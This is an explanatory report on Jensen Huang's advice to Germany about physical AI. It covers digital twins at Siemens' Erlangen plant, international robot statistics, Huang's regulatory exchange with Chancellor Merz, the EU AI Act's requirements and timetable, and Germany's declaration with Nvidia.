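Companies tried this long before today's AI. In the mid-1980s Campbell Soup worked with Texas Instruments to preserve the knowledge of Aldo Cimino, an engineer who had spent more than 40 years with the company and knew its giant soup sterilisers better than anyone. Specialists interviewed him at length and turned his answers into roughly 150 rules that a computer could use to diagnose faults. Such systems worked best on narrow problems that an expert could explain. Many later fell out of use because writing the rules took months and somebody had to revise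 them whenever the equipment changed.

Language models remove much of that labour. A worker can talk while repairing a machine, and the model can transcribe the explanation, generate questions about whatever is unclear and find the right passage when a younger colleague has the same problem years later.

They don't remove the difficulty that the philosopher Michael Polanyi described in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A few years later, the sociologist Harry Collins found an example among laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Those were physicists, who have to write things down as part of their job, whereas a machinist who can hear that a cutting tool is wearing out may never have tried to describe the sound.

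AI can sometimes learn such things without anyone describing them. If a company records the sound of the tool and notes each time the machinist decides to change it, a model can learn which sounds lead to that decision. This takes sensors, a willing machinist and many months of recordings, so a company that waits to interview the machinist until just before retirement has started too late.

### Whether general AI can replace the specialist

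Huang reassured his audience that general AI would never replace specialist knowledge. He said such a system, however clever, would not automatically be the greatest expert in a narrow branch of mechatronics, the combination of mechanics, electronics and software in modern machines. AI could therefore only add to what German engineers can do.

Results from expert work make "never" hard to defend. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, including mechanical and industrial engineering. Experienced professionals compared the models' work with that of human specialists without knowing which was which. The best model in the first round matched or beat the specialist on just under half of the tasks. By December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, and models have improved greatly since then. In mathematics, AI has since solved problems that specialists had failed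 to solve for decades.

The model receives all of this work in writing. OpenAI left manual work out of GDPval, along with tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. Unlike a mathematician's problem, which can be written down in full, a press operator's problem may depend on a slightly bent guide rail that nobody has ever reported. However intelligent the model is, it would have to inspect the press or ask the operator to find out about the rail.

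Huang's premise therefore holds for facts and skills that nobody has recorded, and it weakens as a company writes more down. His own advice speeds this up, because an AI system taught by retiring workers has the specialist knowledge that he said AI could not replace. The company still benefits, since its competitors' systems lack that knowledge, but a worker who has taught the system well may be easier to do without.

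Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which represents employees and is elected by them, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This rule would normally cover cameras and microphones that record how a machinist works. Workers are more likely to share what they know if they have an agreement on what the company will do with it, though a critic might call such negotiations overthinking.

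### A digital twin at work in Erlangen

Huang predicted that every company would have two factories, a real one and a nearly identical digital one. He expects most people in Germany to work mainly in their company's digital twin, a detailed software copy in which they can design and test a product or production line before anyone builds it. This forecast goes too far for the whole country, since about three-quarters of workers in Germany are in services, but it is much more plausible for engineers.

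Physical AI depends on such copies because practising on a real production line is slow, and mistakes break expensive equipment. In a simulation, a robot can fail thousands of times without damaging anything. Simulation also makes up for a lack of data. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but no comparable archive exists to teach a robot what happens when it pushes, grips or drops something. At Huang's keynote, only three of four duck-shaped robots obeyed at once when he ordered them to take a nap, KSL reports.

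Siemens is trying out the approach at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Bavaria, where about 1,000 people make power electronics and automation equipment. In a joint press release, Siemens and NVIDIA described the plant as the first blueprint for factories that AI runs throughout. In their plan, software continuously analyses the factory's digital twin, tests improvements in it and applies the successful ones on the shop floor.

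In October 2026 Siemens presented two applications. One prepares the inspection of new circuit boards. Cameras check each finished board for faults, and their software must be trained to recognize a correct board. Engineers used to wait for physical prototypes, photograph them and set up the inspection equipment by hand, which took several weeks. Now AI generates realistic pictures of the board from its digital twin, and the software trains on those, so the inspection can be ready before the first real board exists.

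The other application plans production. When new orders arrived, planners used to rely largely on experience to balance delivery dates, available materials and the capacity of each production line. An AI agent now draws up several plans and shows the planners how each would affect the factory's targets. A digital twin of the whole plant then checks the proposals before anyone puts them into practice.

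Machine Design's *Factory Tour* reports that Siemens also tests the robots at its Erlangen plant in simulation first, which avoids costly collisions between real ones. Siemens says its software can compare hundreds of layouts for a new factory and cut the design work from days or weeks to hours.

The company attaches impressive numbers to its two new applications:

| Application | What Siemens says it can achieve | Compared with |
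|---|---|---|
| Virtual preparation for new circuit boards | Up to 85% less engineering work | Preparation with physical prototypes and manual set-up |
| The same | Up to 40% less time to market | Not specified |
| Production planning with an AI agent | Up to 20% lower costs | Planning from experience |

Each figure is an upper limit. Siemens gives no average, no number of boards or orders, and no baseline in hours or euros. The 85% applies to preparing production of new boards, not to making them. If preparation used to take an engineer 100 hours, it would now take at least 15. The much smaller gain in time to market makes sense, because a new product also has to wait for things like parts and tests.

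The 20% figure is harder to interpret because Siemens doesn't specify which costs fall. If the cost of running the whole factory fell by 20%, better planning alone would raise productivity by about a quarter. Siemens says the plant's productivity normally grows 7% a year, already a very good rate, so this would be more than three years of growth at once. The figure more likely describes a favourable case or a narrower group of costs.

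Siemens also has a reason to choose its best cases, because it sells the industrial software it uses in Erlangen and customers make around 3,000 visits a year to see the plant. Still, the two companies developed the applications in under ten months and tested them in live production, which is stronger evidence than most announcements about future factories include. The inspection figure is also easy to explain, because nobody has to wait for a prototype any more.

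A typical Mittelstand company could not copy the whole project. Siemens is investing €500 million in the site by 2030, roughly €500,000 per employee, and the plant already used more than 100 AI algorithms. A digital twin also needs accurate data about every machine it represents, so a workshop whose oldest lathe came without digital drawings would have to measure and connect its equipment before it could simulate anything. Smaller companies could more realistically buy one finished application, such as the circuit-board inspection, once Siemens has paid to fix the faults.

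Erlangen also gives some reason to doubt Huang's promise that AI only adds to human ability. The planning agent takes over part of a judgement that planners used to make from experience. It does this by simulating the results, so nobody has to record what the planners know. Cedrik Neike, the Siemens board member in charge of its industrial software and automation business, thinks AI could raise factory automation from 30–40% today to 70–80%, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026). At the midpoints of those ranges, the share left to people would fall from 65% to 25%. This may be welcome in a country running short of skilled workers, but much of the added automation would replace work that people do now.

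### How much of an advantage the factories are

Huang bases his case on the strength of German manufacturing. At the keynote he said that no other region had devoted itself to precise mechanical and electronic systems as Europe had. Precision is hard to compare across countries, but the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, tracks how many industrial robots each country installs and how many it has per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

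| Country | Robots installed in 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 470 |
| Japan | 44,500 | 419 |
| United States | 34,200 | 295 |
| Germany | 27,000 | 429 |

Germany leads the US in robot use for its size. It installed almost four-fifths as many robots as the US with a quarter of the population, and its factories had about 45% more robots per worker. It is roughly level with Japan. The figures support this part of Huang's account. Germany has a highly automated industry to which it can add AI, and US industry is less automated than the country's lead in software would suggest.

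China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, about eleven times as many as Germany. Its installations rose by 7% that year, while Germany's fell by 5%. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China overtook Germany in robots per worker in 2023.

That last comparison is doubtful. China had about 1.76 million industrial robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies only about 37 million manufacturing workers. China's economic census counted more than 100 million, which would put the density at no more than about 176, well below the German and even the American figure. German factories are therefore probably still much more automated on average than Chinese ones, which include many small workshops.

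In competition between countries, the quality and number of the best factories matter more than the average. A German carmaker competes with China's most modern car plants, which are no less efficient because China also has small workshops in the provinces. Installing many robots also helps the companies that make them. Chinese manufacturers supplied 57% of the robots installed in China in 2024, up from about 28% a decade earlier, and each sale gives them more experience and spreads their development costs over more robots. Germany's best-known robot maker, Kuka, has belonged to the Chinese appliance company Midea since 2017.

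These figures show where companies have the equipment, suppliers and technicians to try physical AI. On that measure, Germany has a real advantage over the US, but its advantage over China is shrinking. The figures don't measure physical AI directly, because most industrial robots repeat movements an engineer programmed in advance, and a factory full of them may use no AI.

Huang thought new companies should help Germany catch up. He told Merz that he admired how America keeps reinventing itself through its entrepreneurs, and he welcomed the chancellor's wish to support start-ups. The advice fits physical AI well, because established manufacturers tend to improve the machines they already sell, which don't include humanoid robots. The chief executive of Agile Robots, a Munich company that works with Nvidia, told Reuters that it plans to build 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027. Unitree,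 one of several Chinese competitors, says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025.

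## What Huang told Merz about regulating AI

In London, Huang didn't mention regulation in his remark about Germany, though it would be an obvious thing to blame for German hesitation. Merz raised it in Berlin, after the two had talked about factories, data and start-ups. Huang's answer was more careful than many headlines suggested.

### The exchange

According to Guancha's translation, Merz said that people in Brussels were intensely debating AI rules and often compared Europe's approach with America's. He thought having no rules and having overly strict ones would be equally wrong. He said regulators also had to consider the harm AI could do, some of which had already happened. He asked how Europe could do better than other countries.

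Huang started with safety. He said that an industry without safe products has no future, and that there would be no self-driving car industry if the cars weren't safe. Developers therefore have to build safety and ability together, he argued.

He then described three steps. First, technology companies must invent ways to make AI safe, as Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have to do for self-driving cars. He thought Germany would be extremely good at this. Second, companies must adopt good practice and follow safety standards. Third, industry and government provide oversight that builds on the first two steps, according to the Global Times, which cites Business Insider.

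Huang also advised Merz to regulate what people use AI for, much as governments regulate products that use the internet, rather than the whole underlying technology. He said that if the industry can't flourish, there is nothing to regulate. Germany wants its AI industry to be both thriving and safe, so it needs to balance the two.

Merz answered that common rules were needed at least across Europe, and even worldwide. Huang interrupted him and asked him to give Germany and the industry a chance.

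In IT Home's summary of the same Business Insider report, Merz talks about a middle way only after Huang's advice, and Huang makes his plea in reply. The fuller translation puts the middle way in Merz's opening question, and is more likely to be right because it follows the conversation line by line. The order matters because the plea is a request for light rules if Huang was answering someone looking for a middle way, but sounds more like a request to wait if he was interrupting a call for European and global rules. Huang named no rule that he wanted Merz to drop.

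Huang's plea to give German industry a chance is a weak argument against global rules. Such rules would also bind American and Chinese developers, so they would not put Germany at a disadvantage against the countries it is trying to catch. Merz also can't decide alone how much of a chance to give German industry, because EU AI law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of the 27 member states.

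### What Huang had said in September

Huang had been blunter a few weeks earlier at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, where he urged governments not to base rules on hypothetical harms, according to The News International's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang urges G20 nations to avoid AI rules* (2026). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he thought market forces could manage the risks.

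Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*, reports that a day after that article, at a meeting King Charles held in Scotland, Huang wanted authorities to watch for cases where a use of AI goes wrong and to add laws where needed. He argued that health care, transport and entertainment already have their own rules. He blamed AI's current security problems on companies releasing products too early, and said they should first test them in sealed laboratories, which he called "good old-fashioned engineering."

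In Berlin, Huang said government should have a regular part in oversight, though only at the end. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been polite to a chancellor. Waiting to pass a law until something has gone wrong is reasonable when the damage is small and a company can repair it, but it is a poor rule for accidents that nobody can undo. Merz had already told him that some of the harm was no longer hypothetical.

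### Two claims that headlines merged

The Global Times ran a headline that translates roughly as "Europe doesn't even have this technology, so why talk about regulating it?" Guancha used a similar one, and its editors wrote that many people who follow European AI felt Huang had spoken for them. Both headlines present Huang as telling the chancellor that Europe had no AI and therefore no business regulating it.

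When Huang said that without the technology there is nothing to regulate, he was probably talking about safety technology, which a government can't require before it exists. In Guancha's translation, the remark is part of his first step, and he next says that the industry must invent technology that ensures safety. The remark is also part of that step in the Global Times article, despite the headline. The two versions reached China separately, one from the conversation itself and one from an American news report, so their agreement is good evidence for this reading.

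Huang later made a different point, about companies, when he spoke of a flourishing industry. That is the point that applies to Germany's weakness in AI.

Huang's claim about safety technology is partly right, and the EU AI Act provides a good example. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical details to European standards bodies. The European Commission wanted those standards by 2025, but they were so late that companies faced duties without an agreed way to show compliance. The EU has since postponed the duties, partly for this reason.

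But rules sometimes come before an invention and cause it. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, though they did not yet know how. They needed more time than that, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. If oversight had come only after invention and practice, as Huang proposes, the carmakers would have decided when to make the cuts.

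His claim about a flourishing industry misdescribes European law. The AI Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU or puts one into service there, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when a system runs abroad but somebody uses its results in the EU. The Act also imposes duties on organisations that use AI, as many German companies now do. Even if every German AI developer closed, a Frankfurt bank that used American software to judge loan applicants would still fall under the Act.

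European authorities have regulated imported AI before. In March 2023, when Italy had no chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

A better version of Huang's point is that a country that imports all its AI can set conditions for sale, but foreign companies can decline to sell. Apple withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU for months in 2024 and 2025, citing European competition rules. A country with its own developers has an alternative when that happens, and more engineers who can tell its regulators whether a rule will work. This is a good reason to want an AI industry, but it doesn't mean a country has to build one before it regulates AI.

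### What the AI Act requires

For the most part the Act already does what Huang recommends, because its rules depend on what people use AI for. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, reading employees' emotions at work. It allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. Such uses include selecting job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness, helping to run a power grid and serving as a safety part in certain products. For most other uses the Act demands little or nothing, although people must be able to find out that they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake.

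A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must assess the risks, check its training data for errors and bias, document how the system works, keep automatic records and design the software so that a person can overrule it. It must show that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market. An employer who buys the software must tell applicants that it is in use and assign competent people to supervise it.

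Factories use much less high-risk AI than the debate about industry suggests. The system that checks circuit boards for faults at Siemens' Erlangen plant would hardly qualify, since it does not evaluate people and nobody's safety directly depends on it. A planning agent that distributes orders among production lines is not high-risk either. It would become high-risk if it assigned tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, because the Act treats the management of employees as a sensitive use.

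The Act departs from Huang's advice in its chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of these models must document them, tell those companies what the models can and can't do, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties.

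The Act places stricter duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale damage. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the dangers they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

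These duties are unlikely to apply to a machine builder that follows Huang's other advice and refines an open model on its own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model at the threshold, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. All 10,000 chips in Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud would need nearly ten days to do that many, if each managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Refining a model on maintenance records takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

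### What applies in December 2026

The rules take effect in stages, and the EU has postponed the stage that matters most to industry. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in a package called the digital omnibus, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to them on 7 May 2026.

| Rules | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | In effect since February 2025 |
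| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | In effect since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | Due in August 2027 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | In effect since August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
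| Duties for high-risk AI in products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

When Huang asked Merz to give the industry a chance, the duties for high-risk AI were more than a year away for everyone, so they can't have held Germany back directly. A company may still have dropped a project because it expected them, and changing the date makes planning harder for companies that had begun to prepare.

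The German government had been asking for changes long before Huang came to Berlin. In November 2023, under Merz's predecessor Olaf Scholz, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They wanted developers to commit to codes of conduct instead, and argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology. Huang gave Merz the same advice three years later. The three governments lost the argument, although the final duties were lighter than the Parliament had wanted.

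Under Merz, the German government moved closer to industry's position. In November 2025, Germany and France called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, and at the Hanover trade fair in April 2026, Merz demanded more regulatory freedom for industrial AI. Machine builders had complained about having to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law for the same product.

They largely got what they wanted. Under the May agreement, AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission can add requirements for it to the machinery law instead. A sensor system that stops a robot arm when somebody approaches will still have to be safe, but its maker will follow one set of rules. Medical devices, another strong German industry, did not get the same exemption. The agreement also extends some of the relief for small companies to firms with up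 to 750 employees, including many of the larger Mittelstand companies.

Germany had therefore already obtained much of what Huang recommended, at least for the industry he praised most. From the start, the Act had similarly left cars, including the self-driving Mercedes Huang used as his example, mainly to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

Two weeks after the earlier summit, Merz's emphasis was closer to Huang's than their exchange suggests. At the government's digital summit, he called for more speed on AI in Germany and Europe, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026). He also said that an epochal change was shifting power and resources, and that politicians should respond to it prudently and in line with their values. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) complained that the government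 had talked about growth and the use of data and missed the chance to discuss how society should regulate AI.

### What the Act costs companies

Huang's plea would be stronger if the Act were very expensive to comply with. The usual estimates come from a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and others prepared for the Commission. Based on that study, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these add 5% to 9% to the development cost.

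A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for how it designs, tests and corrects its products) would pay far more. The study estimated that creating one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. A start-up with a single high-risk product could spend more on procedures than on the product. Most German machine builders have had such procedures for decades and would only need to extend them. The Act is therefore likely to be a bigger burden for the young software companies that Huang wants Germany to have than for the manufacturers he was addressing.

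The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, calculated from the same study that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that this estimate applied the highest costs far too widely. They said those costs would arise only for high-risk systems, and only if a company was not already doing any of the required work.

Nobody has measured any of this. The estimates predate ChatGPT and are based on a draft that lawmakers later changed, and the high-risk duties have not started yet. Surveys don't measure it either, because the legal hurdles that companies reported to Bitkom can also include data protection, copyright and liability.

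Uncertainty about the duties may cost companies more than the duties themselves. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes AI in German industry, assessed 106 AI systems that companies used. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but couldn't classify the other 40%. A company in the last group has to pay a lawyer to find out whether it must also pay for compliance, so clear guidance would help it more than another postponement.

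### Regulating uses or models

There are good arguments for Huang's preference for regulating uses of AI. The same model can write advertisements or help decide who gets a mortgage, and only the second use is likely to seriously harm someone. Authorities that approve medical devices or supervise banks already know what goes wrong in their fields, which an AI regulator would have to learn. Rules about uses also still make sense when the underlying technology changes.

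The Act's threshold for models has become outdated by comparison. A developer with the 10,000 chips in the Industrial AI Cloud could reach 10²⁵ calculations in about a month, at the speed assumed above. Developers also keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a model below the threshold today can be more dangerous than one above it in 2023. The Commission can change the threshold and add individual models to the list, but the threshold will always be a crude measure of danger.

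Some risks, though, are not confined to one sector. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Banking rules can require a bank to defend itself, but they don't govern the model used to attack it, and the attackers would not have registered their use as high-risk. Only the developer could test beforehand whether the model would help with such an attack, or cut off the attackers' access.

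Rules for models also protect the companies that build on them. If a German manufacturer puts an American model into a product, it is responsible for the product but can't inspect how the developer trained the model. The Act's documentation duties give the manufacturer some of that information. A law that regulated only uses would leave it answerable for faults it couldn't find. No German company makes a frontier model, so the strictest duties fall mostly on foreign developers, and German industry mostly benefits.

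One of Huang's own comparisons doesn't help his case. In Scotland he said that a company shouldn't release an aircraft engine, or an omelette, before it is ready. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft because a fault in an engine would affect every aircraft that carries it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI model that thousands of companies build into their products.

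Huang wants strict testing in closed laboratories and a delay for anything unsafe, and the Act demands much the same of the strongest models. He and the Act's supporters disagree about whether companies may decide for themselves. Market forces work fairly well when a bad product harms its customers, because they stop buying it, but badly when it harms others, such as a bank that never bought the model. A careful developer also loses time to a careless one unless both have to run the same tests. Ingham reports that Anthropic called for AI companies to set joint safety standards in the same week that Huang rejected new laws. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected. A company of Anthropic's size can more easily afford to meet a common standard.

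In his keynote, Huang presented some of the safety technology he had told Merz must come first. According to the Associated Press, Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry confine AI applications from outside and block them when they violate company policy. This is a sensible precaution for a factory that lets an AI agent change its production plan. But the company that installs the software also writes the policy, and someone who wants to misuse an open model can run it without the software.

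Huang also has a stake in model rules because Nvidia makes its own models, besides selling chips to the developers the rules cover. In June 2024 it released Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion pieces of text. Training it took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly twice the Act's threshold, by the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each piece of text.

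## What the German government agreed with Nvidia

Two German ministries, one responsible for economic affairs and energy and the other for research, technology and space, signed an agreement with Nvidia on the evening of 19 October. They want to work with the company to develop AI models for robots, machines and factories, with Nvidia's own models as the proposed starting point. The public announcements gave no budget or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026).

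### The document

*Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (Daws, 2026) gives the agreement's name as a Joint Declaration of Intent. *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it a memorandum of understanding. Both terms mean a signed statement of shared intentions that usually creates no enforceable duties. If Nvidia lost interest next year, or parliament refused to provide any money, the other side could probably do nothing about it in court.

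Accounts of who agreed to it differ slightly. Stanciuc names the economy ministry, which gave no details, and takes the rest from an Nvidia blog post describing a joint plan with Chancellor Merz and two ministries. n-tv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) also reports that two ministries signed. Nvidia's version makes the document sound more like a personal commitment by Merz than it was.

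The declaration covers models for physical AI. According to EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026), the government also wants specialised, open models for industry and named two Nvidia model families, Nemotron and Cosmos, as possible starting points. The models should draw on German industrial data and engineering expertise. The wider aim is to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use", as quoted in Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*, and to build an industrial AI ecosystem in Europe.

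Nemotron models mainly work with language, so a company could train one on maintenance manuals to answer technicians' questions. Cosmos models generate video of what might happen next, given a picture of a scene and a description of an action. A company that wants a robot to unload crates could train Cosmos further on recordings from its warehouse, then use it to generate thousands of scenes with poor lighting, broken crates or a person stepping in the way. The robot's control software could learn from these scenes without anyone having to film them. Generated video can get the physics wrong, and the robot would learn the error, so the company would still have to test the robot on real crates.

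Starting from Nvidia's models saves Germany most of the cost of training its own. It fits less well with the government's stated goal of technological sovereignty. Nvidia can't take back a model people have already downloaded, but it decides whether to publish a better one, and it designs the software around its models to run best on its own chips.

Open models would create a second difficulty. Huang told Germans to refine their data at home and keep the result. On the same stage, Merz asked the Mittelstand to "open your doors for AI to make use of your data." If the finished models are open, a Chinese machine builder can download them and benefit from the German companies' data used to train them. Companies could get around this by contributing only general data to the shared model, such as how common types of gripper behave, and training private versions on their most valuable records,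 but they would need to know the terms first. *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* (Hintze, 2026) lists who owns the models among the unresolved questions, along with who gets how much money and which contributions are binding.

### The route to smaller companies

The government plans to reach the Mittelstand through the Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of policymakers, businesses, researchers and trade groups. "Industrie 4.0" is the German term for factories whose machines exchange data, and the network has worked on common standards for them since 2013. Its best-known result is the asset administration shell, a standard way to describe a machine digitally so that one manufacturer's software can read data from another's equipment.

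This groundwork is useful because the manufacturers in the IAB study often named incompatible IT systems as an obstacle to AI. A model trained on data from one plant is much easier to use in another if both plants describe their machines in the same way.

Most companies that don't use AI have never considered it. The network is less able to reach them, because a company that sends people to working groups on data standards is probably already interested in AI. A trade association or a machine supplier with a finished product may be more persuasive to companies that have never considered it.

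### What the press expected

The business newspaper Handelsblatt reported on a planned partnership on 15 October. The next day, people in government circles confirmed that a cooperation was coming, according to *Chips* (Knauth, 2026), an article based on material from the news agency dpa. However, the sum of money given in that article still comes from Handelsblatt's report. WinFuture's summary of the Handelsblatt report also mentions about a dozen participating companies and a link to SOOFI, a German project for open language models.

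| What Handelsblatt reported | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Work on physical AI and on models for factories | Confirmed in the declaration |
| About a dozen companies | An official website also expected about a dozen before the signing |
| Public investment in the hundreds of millions of euros | The government announced no sum |
| State-funded compute and model training in Deutsche Telekom's cloud | Not part of the announcement |
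| A link to SOOFI | Unconfirmed, though Hintze expects it |

On the morning of the signing, deutschland.de, Germany's official information portal for readers abroad, published *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026). The article named Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs among the expected participants, and robotics, manufacturing and autonomous driving as the fields. The companies listed had not necessarily promised anything. After the signing, the government said more generally that it wanted industry and researchers to take part.

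The missing sum matters most, because it determines what kind of project this is. At €3 per chip per hour, a plausible price for a large customer, renting all 10,000 chips in the Industrial AI Cloud for a year would cost about €263 million. The money that Handelsblatt mentioned would let the state rent most of the site for months, or all of it for a year or more, while a few million would pay for workshops and some experiments.

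Most of the rent would go to Deutsche Telekom, which has already bought the chips. Nvidia would benefit indirectly, since a cloud with a reliable customer is easier to expand. Renting would reserve existing chips for the project without giving Germany any more compute, so other customers would have to wait or go elsewhere until Deutsche Telekom bought more.

The government's Hightech Agenda, a programme for key technologies, also includes funds for AI. The economy ministry is preparing a European programme for industrial AI, with more than €1 billion in funding for areas such as robotics and autonomous production, according to Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry*. Companies had until 21 January 2026 to submit ideas. A company applying alone needed a project worth more than €50 million, while joint projects generally had to exceed €20 million. Few Mittelstand companies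 could meet the €50 million threshold, so most would need a larger partner.

### SOOFI

SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) is a project that aims to give German business and society a large language model that anyone can use and adapt. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, several universities and institutes of the Fraunhofer research organisation work on it with companies such as Merantix Momentum, a Berlin AI developer. The federal government contributed €20 million.

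In August 2026 the project presented its first model, SOOFI S, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training it took at most about 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the rule of thumb used above for Nvidia's model. That is roughly half the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Nvidia had used almost four times as many calculations for Nemotron-4 340B two years earlier. SOOFI S is therefore a respectable research model, but far behind the most advanced models.

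SOOFI's funding officially ended in the summer of 2026, just as the first model came out. Hintze expects the Nvidia partnership to continue the work, with SOOFI developing further models while a second strand covers robots and simulation. That would make sense because the team has recent experience of training a model from scratch and larger versions are due to follow. It would also change the project's character, since a consortium that set out to build a sovereign European alternative would be working with the American company that already supplies its chips, and perhaps starting from that company's models.

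### The Industrial AI Cloud

The declaration builds on an earlier project between Germany and Nvidia. After Huang visited Merz in Berlin on 13 June 2025, the government announced that Nvidia would invest in German AI infrastructure with local partners. heise online's *Germany wants to lead in AI* lists the promises. Nvidia was to provide hardware, software and expertise. Deutsche Telekom was to run a cloud with at least 10,000 chips for manufacturers, ready within nine months. The state was to be an "anchor customer" by pooling its demand for computing power, and the partners planned courses in AI skills.

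Deutsche Telekom built the project with Nvidia and the data-centre company Polarise for €1 billion, according to Hintze. The companies presented it and its first customers in November 2025. It began operating in Munich in early 2026, roughly on schedule and quickly for a German infrastructure project. The partners saved time by putting the equipment into an existing building, which avoided much of the planning that delays new sites.

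Two claims about the site were too generous. The government said in June 2025 that Nvidia would build at least one "AI gigafactory" in Germany as part of the initiative, but the site is far too small to meet the EU's description of one. Deutsche Telekom's *For a sovereign Germany* (2025) put the increase in the country's AI computing power at around 50%. Nvidia's standard server with eight of these chips draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need about 18 megawatts before cooling. That would add only 3% or 4% to the 530 megawatts of AI capacity Germany had in 2025. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, but not nearly enough to explain a 50% increase, so the company was probably using a narrower measure of AI computing power.

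SAP, Germany's largest software company, supplies the business software on the site, partly for public authorities. According to NVIDIA, Siemens planned to use the cloud for its own AI services and for those it sells to customers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were to run simulations on digital twins of their vehicles. NVIDIA reported in June 2025 that the robot maker Neura Robotics wanted computing power for the centres where it trains its machines. Leibniz University Hannover also booked more than 1,000 of the chips to train SOOFI's models, so the further training there that Handelsblatt reported would expand an existing arrangement.

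This customer list fits Huang's advice to manufacturers well, but it is weaker evidence that the cloud has reached the Mittelstand, because the best-known customers are very large companies and start-ups that already worked with Nvidia. The October 2026 declaration takes a different approach to reaching smaller companies, which is to develop models they could use without knowing how to train one.

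### What Nvidia is putting in

Huang said Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in Germany over the past year. EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia's Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026) dates the statement to 20 October, but Schwarzwälder Bote's *Wirtschaftspolitik* (2026), a dpa report, gave the figure at 20:22 on 19 October. Huang also estimated that about half of all companies founded in Germany in the previous two years were AI companies. Germans start several hundred thousand businesses a year, including hairdressers and restaurants, so he must have meant technology start-ups.

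Nvidia also plans to invest in four more German companies:

- Agile Robots, in Munich, makes robots that learn tasks from data.
- Avelios Medical, also in Munich, makes software for hospitals.
- Mirelo, in Berlin, develops AI that generates sound for videos.
- Reflex Aerospace builds satellites.

Only Agile Robots clearly works on physical AI, the subject of the declaration. It is also an anchor customer of the Industrial AI Cloud, so some of the money Nvidia invests in it may pay for the use of Nvidia chips and add to demand for them. This arrangement is common in the industry and often sensible, because a robotics company needs compute.

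Nvidia gave no amount for any of the four stakes, but described them as part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion across Europe. Several articles mention that commitment next to the German figure. At the summit, Made for Germany, a business group that Siemens and Deutsche Bank helped to found, estimated that Germany could attract up to €4.1 trillion of investment and financing by 2035.

| Sum | What it measures | Status |
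|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 billion | Nvidia's investments in Germany over the past year | Already invested, according to Huang |
| Undisclosed | Nvidia's stakes in the four German companies | Planned |
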